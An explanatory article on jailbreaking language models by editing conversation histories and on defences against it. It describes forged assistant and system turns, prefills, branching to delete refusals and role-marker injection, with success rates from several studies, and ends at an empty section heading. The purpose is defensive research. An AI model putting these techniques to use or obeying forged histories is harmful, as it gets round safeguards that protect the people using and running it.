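# Defences against edited conversation histories used to jailbreak language models

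## How a chat history reaches the model and who can change it

A conversation history is the list of earlier messages that a language model receives with each new request. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products keep no memory of a chat between replies, so software has to send them the history again each time. Whoever supplies the history can often rewrite it, including the messages labelled as the model's, and some people do this to get answers the model would otherwise refuse. Developers can defend against this by keeping the history on their own servers, checking it cryptographically, training models to refuse even when the history has been tampered with, sending suspicious conversations to a slower second check, limiting repeated attempts, or logging who changed what. Which of these defences can work depends on how the history reaches the model and who handles it on the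 way.

### From the chat window to the model

A language model retains nothing from a chat between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the application adds it to the end of the conversation so far and passes the whole list to the model, which computes a reply from that list.

Each entry in the list is a turn, which consists of some text and a role, a label for whose text it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, lists the common roles as "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for instructions on how the model should act. The system turn usually comes first, and users of chat products normally don't see it.

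Developers reach a model through an API, a programming interface. A stateless API keeps no record of the chat, so the developer's software must resend the history with each request. Anthropic's API works this way by default, according to its *Using the Messages API*, and OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the developer. Providers chose the stateless design because it scales well, according to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*. The design also means that the history is ordinary data in somebody's software. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) describes the history as infrastructure, which people can modify, rather than a property of the model.

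OpenAI's *Conversation state* includes a three-turn knock-knock joke. The table shows those turns as data, next to the same history after someone has altered the assistant's turn.

| Position | Role | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | knock knock. | knock knock. |
| 2 | assistant | Who's there? | Sorry, I only do riddles. |
| 3 | user | Orange. | Orange. |

The altered second turn is a forged turn, meaning a message attributed to the model that the model did not write or that someone changed afterwards. Both versions are valid requests with the same roles in the same order, and nothing in either list shows which conversation took place.

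Before the model can use the list, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Special marker tokens show where each turn begins and ends and which role it has. Each model learns a particular set of markers in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that started from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's. The software usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens a new assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because a chat model still works by continuing text.

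The "assistant" label shows only which role the software assigned to a passage, so it is no evidence of who wrote it. Anthropic's *Create a Message* states that the caller specifies the prior turns and the model generates the next one. The model has no log of its past replies to check those turns against. At best, it could guess from style that a turn is out of character, which is much weaker than checking a record.

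### The kinds of change

The joke above shows the simplest edit, which is to rewrite an assistant turn and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. A person can also insert an assistant turn that never happened, or a whole invented exchange. Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack relies on a single invented assistant turn.

After the model refuses a request, someone can delete both the request and the refusal from the history, then ask again in other words. Every remaining turn is genuine, so a defence that checks only for sentences the model didn't write will miss the deletion. A defence against deletion has to protect the order and completeness of the history as well as its wording.

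A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's next reply, which the model then continues. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, the developer ends the request with an assistant message that reads "The answer is (" and the model supplies only the letter C. Technically, a prefill differs little from a forged turn. The model treats a forged turn as a finished message and answers whatever follows it, but continues a prefill from mid-sentence. In Hugging Face's library, a single setting turns the last message into a prefill by stripping its end marker. Developers use prefills to force a format or skip a preamble, but an attacker can also use them to choose the opening words of an answer that the model might otherwise have begun with a refusal.

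A user can branch a conversation without being able to edit the model's replies. They go back to one of their own messages, change it and have the model generate a new reply from that point. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat*, a help page for a business chat product, describes the usual behaviour, in which the edited message starts a new branch and the messages that followed the original stay on the old one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* describes a related ChatGPT feature that copies a conversation, up to a chosen reply, into a new chat.

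Branching is awkward to defend against. If the user edits the message that drew a refusal, the refusal drops out of the path that reaches the model, much as if someone had deleted it. The model still wrote every assistant turn that remains, in reply to the messages that now precede it, so proving that it wrote them would not help. According to *Conversation Forking*, an entry in the AATMF catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a model cannot tell a conversation that developed naturally from one that a user assembled by selective editing.

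### Who can make which change

Access varies greatly by position. The table shows the access each position has without special defences designed to change it, except for the limits noted there.

| Who | Rewrite or insert an assistant turn | Delete a refusal | Prefill the next reply | Branch from an earlier point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a chat window with a server-held history | No | Only by branching | No | Yes, where the product allows editing |
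| Developer calling a stateless API | Yes | Yes | Only on models that accept it | Yes |
| Visitor to a website chatbot | Only if the browser supplies the history and nobody checks it | Same condition | Only if the chatbot software and the model both let it through | Same condition as for rewriting |
| Intruder who can write to the stored history | Yes | Yes | Usually not, since the user's next message comes afterwards | Yes, by cutting the history short |
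| Person running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Users of the big chat products have the least ability to change the history. According to Microsoft, ChatGPT and Copilot maintain the conversation on their own servers and are therefore immune to its attack. Users can still branch a conversation by editing their own messages, but products differ in how much of this they permit. Opal Chat lets people edit any message they have sent. In *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that an update had left them able to edit only their latest message. In another post, *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a user reports that an edited message becomes the main path and the earlier branch can't be reached. Editing the latest message is enough to remove a refusal the user has just received, but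 it doesn't let them go back ten turns.

A developer calling a stateless API can, by design, change almost anything in the chat history. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". The exceptions are fairly new. Only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill, which is the start of a reply written by the developer, and all other Claude models return an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that Claude Fable 5.2, launched on November 9, 2026, rejects a request if the developer's code has edited an earlier message and then sends back the model's encrypted reasoning from a later turn.

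Visitors to a website chatbot often have more control over the conversation history than users of a chat window, though they should have the same. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, found on more than 10,000 sites. Three keep a connection open, which preserves the conversation by itself. The other 14 use ordinary web requests and have to store the conversation somewhere. Eight of these, on about 8,000 sites, store it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of the history back with each message. The plugins don't check the history when it arrives, so a visitor who tampers with the request can change the assistant's turns or add new ones.

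Seven of the eight plugins also accept invented system messages, which is arguably worse because commercial models are trained to give system messages more authority than user messages, on the assumption that only the developer can write them. None of the eight showed any sign of the tampering in its dashboard, so site owners would have had trouble noticing it. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, fixed it. The second most popular stayed vulnerable but began to log a warning. A plugin that looks sound from outside can still carry a related risk. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, warns anyone who offers a public chat box to make sure that visitors cannot use it to slip structured data into the message stream.

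Storing the history on a server takes it out of the visitor's control but leaves it exposed to anyone who breaks into the server. According to Giovanny and colleagues, an outsider might get in through the history store, the software between the application and the model, a database from which the application retrieves documents, or a memory that several AI agents share. In a 2026 case, CodeWall reported that its autonomous hacking agent had gained read and write access to the database behind Lilli, the internal chat platform of the consultancy McKinsey. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts that the agent could have overwritten. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it fixed it within hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*. The company also said it found no evidence that anyone had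 accessed client data. An intruder of this kind targets the person chatting, whereas the other people in the table edit histories that feed their own conversations.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, outside the developer's control. The person running it builds the token sequence directly, so they can make any edit, including prefilling the model's private reasoning if the model exposes it as a separate field. Microsoft concedes that this case is difficult to address completely unless developers change the model's input format to support cryptographic signatures. Even then, someone who controls the machine could presumably remove the signature check.

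### Jailbreaks and the two error measures

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around a model provider's safeguards. Kaya and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves the provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection adds a third party, the developer of an application, whose instructions the attacker subverts. For example, a visitor who gets a shoe shop's chatbot to write computer code has broken the shop's rules, but quite possibly none of the provider's. The same forged turn can be used for either attack, and research on one often applies to the other.

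The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what it should have refused. It depends on what the researchers count as an attempt. Microsoft repeated its attack up to five times for each task and model, and counted a success if any try worked. If each try succeeds 20% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Measuring success per try or over five tries is legitimate, but this means that a 20% rate in one paper and a 67% rate in another may reflect the same model behaving in the same way.

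Most edits are innocent. People edit earlier messages to fix a typo or add context without starting over, which is how GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) presents the feature. Developers also routinely write assistant turns by hand.

The other measure is therefore the false positive rate, the share of legitimate conversations that a defence wrongly flags. Giovanny and colleagues found that classic defences that search for suspicious patterns flagged 35 to 50% of benign sessions. They also tested a crude baseline that refuses. Models using it went along with planted falsehoods in only 2.4% of attacks, which would look excellent on its own, but the baseline also ruined between 33 and 100% of the benign turns.

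When attacks are rare, most of a defence's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. If 1,000 of a million conversations contain a hostile edit, a check with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 9,990 legitimate conversations. Even if it also catches every attack, about 91% of its alarms are false.

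## Why changed turns weaken a model's refusals

A language model that refuses a request may answer it if the conversation history shows the model already complying. Researchers at Microsoft tested this in 2025 with the Context Compliance Attack, which inserts one invented turn so that the model appears to have already started discussing a forbidden subject. The user's message then does not have to contain anything harmful.

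The paper covers 18 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, and 11 tasks that range from a profane rant about inflation to a manual for a weapon. Microsoft's blog post also gives a total of 11 tasks, but its table lists only ten, omitting a fictional scene of date rape. The researchers allowed up to five tries per task and checked the outputs by hand.

All the models except the two Llama-2 models, which resisted all 11 tasks, produced forbidden material. Most tasks succeeded on the first try. Sexual content was the hardest to obtain and sometimes took all five tries. The researchers also noticed that a model that had complied on one subject could become more willing to discuss related ones.

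The paper doesn't report results for the same requests without the invented turn. Some models might have written the profane rant anyway, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the forgery. That doubt is much smaller for the weapon manual. Microsoft's two recommended fixes, storing the history on the server and signing it cryptographically, would keep forged turns from reaching the model but wouldn't make it better at resisting them.

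### The pull of earlier answers

A common explanation is self-consistency. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, sets it out in *Sockpuppeting* (2026), a report on tests of prefills. Training teaches models to write coherent text that doesn't contradict itself, so a model whose reply already starts with agreement tends to carry on instead of backtracking. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which the attacker has already written in a prefill.

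In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) used harmless questions to measure how much a model's earlier answer affects its next one. Armstrong gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, and inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question, in effect a one-word forged turn. Switching the inserted word changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other.

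Earlier answers clearly affect later ones, but not always in the direction that self-consistency might suggest. Among models with instruction training, which teaches them to act as assistants, a planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of the opposite effects are sensible, because if chess is a sport it is less likely to be mainly a hobby. But for one model, the share was 12% when the system turn told it to answer as a survey respondent and 81% when the system turn described a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so their logic can't explain the difference.

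Refusals can also weaken in conversations that nobody has edited. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing the request, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and request, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the fifty-first.

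The replies kept getting less safe even in stretches where the simulated user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the history and make further concessions more likely. They also warn that a message the classifier rates as safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, so the history may not be the whole cause. If they are right about the history, forging a turn is a faster way to reach a state that a persistent user can sometimes reach without forging anything, and checking who wrote each turn would not detect the unforged attack.

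The same reasoning may explain why people delete refusals from the history. If one concession makes another more likely, a refusal may also make later refusals more likely, and deleting it would remove that influence. None of these experiments tested this directly.

### What a prefill does inside the model

Prefills are easier to study than forged earlier turns because the user's request stays the same and only the start of the reply changes. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used prefills to look for the point at which refusal fails. Its main experiments covered four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short affirmative prefill cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Refusal rates fell somewhat less in two larger models, from 98% to 24% in one with 7 billion parameters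 and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

Kwon first tested whether the models had failed to recognise the requests as harmful. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, gave each request a harm score between 0 and 1 based on the activity at the end of the user's message. Qwen2.5-1.5B represented requests as harmful even when it answered them after a prefill. Those requests scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless requests.

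Part of this result was inevitable, because a model processes text in order and a prefill can't alter activity the model has already computed for the request before it. Kwon had to show by experiment that the signal was strong to begin with, and that the model wasn't simply answering the requests it had rated as less harmful. The signal still has some influence on the outcome. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm scores predicted which ones, though only moderately well.

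Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the harm signal to the model's activity during the reply. Adding it over the first half of the reply, including the prefill, restored refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it only over the second half gave 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the position where the reply starts gave 9%. So refusal depends on a stretch of several tokens near the beginning, which the attacker has partly filled. Kwon also recorded how the model's activity differs when it is refusing and added that difference to the early part of the reply. This restored refusals to 74% on requests not used to make the recording, while a random change of the same size restored none.

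In another experiment, Kwon tested whether the model has to keep using the prefill in order to comply. Models use earlier tokens to produce new ones through a mechanism called attention. Kwon blocked the early part of the generated reply from attending to the prefill and, as a control, blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Condition, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Replies with harmful instructions |
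|---|---|---|
| Prefill, nothing blocked | 3% | 51% |
| Attention to the prefill blocked early in the reply | 24% | 18% |
| Equal attention to other text blocked early in the reply | 1% | 50% |
| Attention to the prefill blocked late in the reply | 4% | 53% |

Blocking early attention to the prefill raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval: 12 to 30). This difference was measured against one of the three control runs, whereas the table gives the average of all three. About three-quarters of replies still contained no refusal, so attention to the prefill is only part of the mechanism. But harmful instructions became much rarer, which means many of the replies without a refusal were no longer useful to an attacker.

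Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly because the model continues whatever text is already there, not because the prefill switches off trained refusals. The evidence comes from repeating the experiment on a version of the model without safety training, which had no trained refusals to switch off. Blocking early attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety training gave similar results. Safety training mostly determines what the model does once the prefill has less influence. A return to refusing is less dependable than the first result suggests, because the recovery in refusals didn't clearly recur in the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model.

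This explanation is simpler than self-consistency because it assumes only that the model continues text, as all language models do, and not that it is motivated to agree with what it said before.

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked the refusal and harm signals through the prefill itself, using a technique that translates a model's internal activity into related words, such as "sorry" for refusal and "dangerous" for harm. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harm signal was still detectable. On three models with no added defence, the attack success rate rose from 54–89% with a short prefill to 83–94% with a 500-token one.

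### What this means for monitors

Kwon infers that a monitor reading the model's activity at the end of the request is immune to prefills, because the prefill comes too late to affect it. Prefills can still affect a monitor that judges by whether the model refuses. The probe flagged every harmful request in the main test set and none of the ordinary harmless ones. It did worse on unfamiliar material, flagging 12% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and giving harmful requests with different phrasing an average score of 0.49, just under its threshold of 0.5. Kwon also points out that monitoring before the prefill isn't new, since providers already run classifiers on users' input, and prefills can't affect those either.

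This immunity doesn't extend to forged earlier turns, which come before the user's latest message and so can change the model's activity at the point where the monitor reads it. A filter that checks only the latest message can also miss Microsoft's attack, because the harmful subject may appear only in the invented turn. A monitor meant to catch forged turns therefore has to read the whole history and can't treat the assistant's turns as safe.

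*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines Crescendo, an attack that approaches a forbidden subject gradually over several turns. As the conversation went on, the model's internal activity moved towards the pattern typical of harmless requests, and the paper suggests that the model came to represent even its final, harmful answer as benign. A forged history might have the same effect, leaving no clear harm signal to read. But the evidence comes from gradual conversations, and a single blunt forgery might leave more of the signal in place.

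### Success rates on larger and commercial models

The largest test of prefills comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two other models both rated the reply as substantially helpful to the harmful purpose.

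For most of the large recent models, the best single kind of prefill worked on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. When an attack counted as successful if any of the 115 tries worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of these models, and 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, so the weakness Kwon studied in small models also affects large ones, although the internal mechanism may differ.

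Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Most of the large models did fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so a prefill could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points.

Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if the model refused in its final answer after writing harmful material in its reasoning, as several models did. That is fair for an open-weight model, whose user can read the reasoning, but would be too harsh for a product that hides it. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate with all tries counted was either 25% or at least 99%, depending on which part of the reply contained the prefill. The researchers didn't verify that the harmful answers were factually correct.

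Trend Micro's figures look far more reassuring. In the company's study, Do reports testing 11 models with 420 probes each, although the results table lists only ten models. The probes sought malicious code or the text of the system turn, and some combined a prefill with forged earlier turns. Seven of the listed models accepted the prefill, and the attack worked on all seven, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of probes on GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet had the second-highest rate, at 8.3%. Because Do gives no results for the same probes without a prefill, some of the lowest rates might reflect requests that the model would have answered anyway.

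The other three models scored zero because the API rejected the prefill before it reached them. One was Llama-3.1-8B, accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service. When Yang and colleagues ran the instruction-trained version of that model themselves, a short prefill succeeded on 54 to 65% of harmful requests. The protection therefore came from Amazon's service, and downloaded copies of the model don't have it.

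### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The studies differ in what they changed, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as success.

| Study | What the attacker wrote | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An earlier assistant turn | Any of up to five tries, checked by people | Nearly all of 18 models produced forbidden material |
| Kwon | The start of the reply | One reply without a listed refusal phrase | 95–100% in four small models |
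| Yang and colleagues | The start of the reply | One reply that a classifier labelled harmful | 54–89% with short prefills in three models |
| Struppek and colleagues | The start of the reply | Any of 115 tries, with two judges in agreement | Close to 100% in nearly all large recent models |
| Do | The start of the reply, sometimes with earlier turns | Each probe on its own | 0.5–15.7% in seven models |

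The number of tries alone could explain much of the gap between the last two rows. If every try had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 115 tries would succeed about 44% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, and some requests may never work, so this isn't a prediction for GPT-4o-mini.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks was flawed because it gave them different numbers of attempts. The jailbreak with an 89% success rate had 392 attempts at each request, while the one with a 31% success rate had only one. They also found that researchers sometimes choose requests that aren't really harmful. One set of 160 included questions about the subscription models of adult websites, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy.

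Judges add errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate, α, is 50% for two models. If a judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate will be 60%. If the same judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the second model and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate will be 46%. The second model then looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

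The choice of judge can matter even more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack at 96.0% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and at 2.7% when another model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The attack involved translation, and many replies had only translated the request back into English. Kwon also relied on refusal phrases, but checked a sample of the replies and found that 45 of 48 non-refusals from Qwen2.5-1.5B contained harmful content.

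A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems. Yang and colleagues tested the same models on the same requests with and without a short prefill, using the same judge and allowing one reply each time. Harmful answers rose from 0–10% of requests without the prefill to 54–89% with it.

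## Keeping the history on the server and restricting what clients may send

The simplest defence against forged turns is to stop accepting the history from the client. Instead, the provider or the application stores each user message and model reply, and the client sends only a conversation identifier and a new message. The server looks up the stored turns, adds the new message under the role "user" and passes the whole list to the model.

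Under this arrangement, a client can't rewrite, insert or delete an assistant turn, because its requests don't contain any. The server must still assign the role of each new message itself, since a visitor who can choose the label can choose "assistant". It must check that the conversation identifier belongs to the person using it, or one visitor could add messages to another's conversation. It must also call the model itself. One of the eight vulnerable website plugins that Kaya and colleagues found called the model from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site owner's OpenAI key. That plugin was used on more than 130 sites, and anyone who copied a key could send any history they liked at the owner's expense.

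### How much forging helped against website chatbots

Kaya and colleagues chose plugins for their study from 116 search results in the marketplace for WordPress, a popular tool for building websites, and from commercial plugins that work on any site. They dropped plugins that few sites used, that didn't work or that site owners couldn't customise, which left seven from WordPress and ten commercial ones. They installed each plugin on a test site and inspected its network traffic. To count the sites affected, they searched an August 2024 archive covering 38.3 million web domains for the plugins' code and found it on 10,417 sites, including the roughly 8,000 with unprotected histories.

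The researchers visited a random 200 of these 10,417 sites and found a working chatbot on only 125. But use of the plugins was also growing. By the study's counts for April 2025, about 5,700 sites used one of the seven plugins that remained unfixed. That figure excludes the most popular plugin, whose maker had fixed the vulnerability.

The researchers used the attack on 300 live sites that ran the most popular plugin while it was still vulnerable, trying to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions in the system turn. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged assistant turn on 55% and a forged system message on 56%. The researchers had no access to the real prompts, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. The forged messages also contained instructions that the plain request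 lacked, so the role label may not account for the whole difference.

A controlled experiment avoided that problem by putting the same instructions either in the user's message or in a forged turn. The researchers built a chatbot for a water bottle shop and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with ten tries for each combination. They tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short Python program, and use its notification tool to post an outside link to a company-wide Slack channel. The loose system prompt in the table set no firm limits on what the chatbot could do, while the strict one told it to stay within its role. The percentages are averages over all 11 models.

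| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Success from a user message | Success from a forged assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| Write a program | Loose | 10% | 59% |
| Write a program | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| Write a program | Strict, with a ban on coding | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% |
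| Misuse the notification tool | Strict | 38% | 67% |

Kaya and colleagues conclude that forging made unwanted behaviour three to eight times more likely, but the table shows that the advantage depended heavily on the goal. A strict system prompt stopped user messages from extracting the prompt or getting a program written, and forging a turn largely undid that protection. With the notification tool, results differed sharply by model. The three Gemini models misused the tool every time a user message told them to, so protecting the history wouldn't have helped. Claude Sonnet 4 misused it in none of 30 tries with a user message and in all 30 with a forged assistant turn. These models are now old, and the researchers chose the attacker's wording for its effectiveness, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products and the comparison between roles is more useful.

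The role matters so much partly because models are trained to rank system messages above user messages, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. The training examples show users trying to override the developer from the user role, so they don't prepare the model for an attacker's message labelled "system". With the loose prompt, the five OpenAI models wrote the program in 98% of tries after a forged system message, 52% after a forged assistant turn, and none after a user message. A server that controls the labels keeps the model in the conditions it was trained for.

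### What a server-held history leaves open

Users can still branch a server-held conversation to get rid of a refusal, but the server keeps the abandoned branch, whereas a stateless API does not. The application can therefore limit which messages users may edit, or consider the earlier refusal when deciding how to handle the new attempt.

Keeping the history on the server also doesn't help when every turn is genuine and the user wears down the model's limits. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined conversations from its website and app that users had rated or harm classifiers had flagged. Claude's limits eroded gradually over a long conversation far more often than unwanted material appeared in the early turns, though the sample isn't representative of ordinary chats.

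Someone who breaks into a user's account can do only what that user can, which is to read, continue and perhaps branch the conversations, but not rewrite the model's replies. Someone who breaks into the database may be able to change any turn in any conversation, and the server will pass the changed turns to the model as genuine. Developers can reduce the damage by letting the chat software add turns but not change old ones, or by checking the stored turns cryptographically.

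### Neutralising role markers in user text

The server stores turns separately, but software converts them into one sequence of tokens for the model, with marker tokens at the turn boundaries. If a user types the characters that spell a marker and the software converts them into the real marker token, the model receives a turn boundary in the middle of the user's message. The text after that boundary can then pass as a reply from the model, even though the stored history is intact.

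The software therefore has to neutralise role markers in user text. It can reject a message that contains them, delete them, or encode them as ordinary characters, so that real marker tokens come only from the server. Encoding is the least disruptive option, because programmers sometimes have good reason to discuss the markers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI rejects such messages and returns an error.

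An older Anthropic interface was harder to protect in this way. It took the whole conversation as one string, in which ordinary words marked the speakers, so a user's message could contain the same words. Anthropic has since replaced it with an interface that takes a list of messages, each with a role field. The server can now tell where a message begins and ends without interpreting its text.

Neutralising the markers may not be enough, because language models don't process their input according to a fixed grammar. Databases do, so programmers can reliably solve the similar problem of user text that contains commands. Wei and colleagues argue that models recognise a history by its meaning as well as by its markers, so a passage that merely looks like a conversation may be enough to mislead them.

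They measured this with a harmless test. They held a real conversation with a model, then sent a user message containing a different, invented conversation and asked the model to repeat its last reply. They counted the imitation as successful if the answer contained more than half of the invented reply and less than half of the real one. An automated search found formats that worked without the model's own markers, so a filter for those markers would have missed them.

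When Wei and colleagues requested forbidden content through user messages that imitated a conversation history, their best success rates were 98% on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama-2 and 86% on Llama-3. These models are all several generations old. Kaya and colleagues tested newer models and had low success rates with user messages, but those messages gave instructions outright and didn't imitate a history. Their results therefore don't show that newer models resist imitated histories.

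Neutralising markers is still worthwhile because it stops attackers from creating a real turn boundary, so they can only hope the model mistakes an imitation for one. The rest of the protection has to come from the model's training or a separate check of the text. Microsoft recommends input and output filters as an additional layer. A filter that judges a passage by its subject can work regardless of format.

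### Rejecting turns that the client wrote

A provider could also leave the history with the client but restrict what the client may put in it. The broadest rule would reject every assistant turn that a client supplies. A stateless API can't apply this rule by itself, because the client has to send back the model's genuine replies and the server can't tell them from forged ones. The provider would have to store the replies or verify them cryptographically.

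An individual application can apply the rule more easily because it controls both the web page and the server behind it. The maker of the most popular plugin in the study by Kaya and colleagues moved message handling to the server within about two months of learning of the flaw. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some of its workflows depend on being able to modify messages.

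Another rule limits system messages. When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, the Claude and Gemini interfaces accepted only one system message, at the top level of the request, and plugins that passed on a forged one usually got an error. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule for Claude Opus 4.8 and later models, letting developers place system messages after a user turn, subject to rules about their position. This is useful for changing instructions partway through a long conversation, but if a plugin passes on visitors' role labels without checking them, it could also allow an attack that the older interface would have blocked.

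A ban on prefills is easier to enforce, because the server only has to check the role of the last message. Anthropic introduced this restriction with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. It said it planned to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that still accepted prefills, from its API on November 30.

Anthropic didn't give security as its reason for removing prefills in either of the documents that announced the change. The release notes state only that Opus 4.6 doesn't support them. The system card describes the removal as "part of a change to our API" and adds that prefills had been a significant avenue for misuse in earlier models, but it doesn't present the misuse as the reason. Anthropic was at least aware of the security benefit, since it told the model that scored its safety tests not to treat behaviour after a prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse.

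The restriction doesn't stop forged earlier turns. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on the data company Databricks's forum, cormierjohn quotes the error that a prefill produces with Claude Opus 4.7, "The conversation must end with a user message." This check covers the role label on the last message, not who wrote the earlier ones, so a forged history can easily pass it. The altered knock-knock joke, in which the assistant claims to do only riddles, would pass because it ends with the user's "Orange."

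Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to histories that falsely showed it cooperating with misuse, though less so than other models. The evidence comes from an automated audit of about 2,400 investigations per model, in which another model questioned Claude and could insert harmful turns attributed to it. The audit's average scores reflect severity as well as frequency, so they can't be converted into an attack success rate. Anthropic also calls prefill more powerful than false histories, which fits Kwon's finding that refusal depends heavily on the first part of a reply. Refusing prefills therefore blocks the more powerful technique but doesn't prevent clients from sending false histories.

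### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer

All three companies have let clients write assistant turns, and Kaya and colleagues forged such turns in their 2025 tests of models from each company. OpenAI also offers the option of keeping the history on its servers, and some of the plugins in the study could use its Threads feature to do this.

Anthropic added a similar option, called message threads, as a beta on November 2, 2026. The API keeps the conversation on the server, and each later request sends only the new messages. Anthropic presents this as a way to make requests smaller and start replies sooner, not as a security measure. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. To continue the conversation after that, the application needs its own copy of the history, which it must keep where the user can't change it.

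Message threads are optional, so they can protect a developer from its users but not the provider from the developer. Someone who wants to jailbreak Claude through the API can ignore them and send an invented history in the ordinary way. To prevent that, a provider would have to make server-held history compulsory or check the histories that clients send. Anthropic has moved some way towards checking. *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to keep conversations append-only, adding messages but not editing old ones, and the API can reject a request if anything before a piece of the model's encrypted reasoning has changed.

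Anthropic goes further in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which it runs the software around the model. Clients start a session and send user messages to it. Since October 2026, Anthropic has used the origin of text in a session to decide which web pages an agent may fetch. The agent can open an address that appeared in a user message or a search result, but not one that appeared only in Claude's output. This reduces the risk that an agent will leak data by putting it into a web address. The rule depends on reliable role labels, because a client that could relabel Claude's output as a user message could get around it.

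### Storage costs and zero data retention

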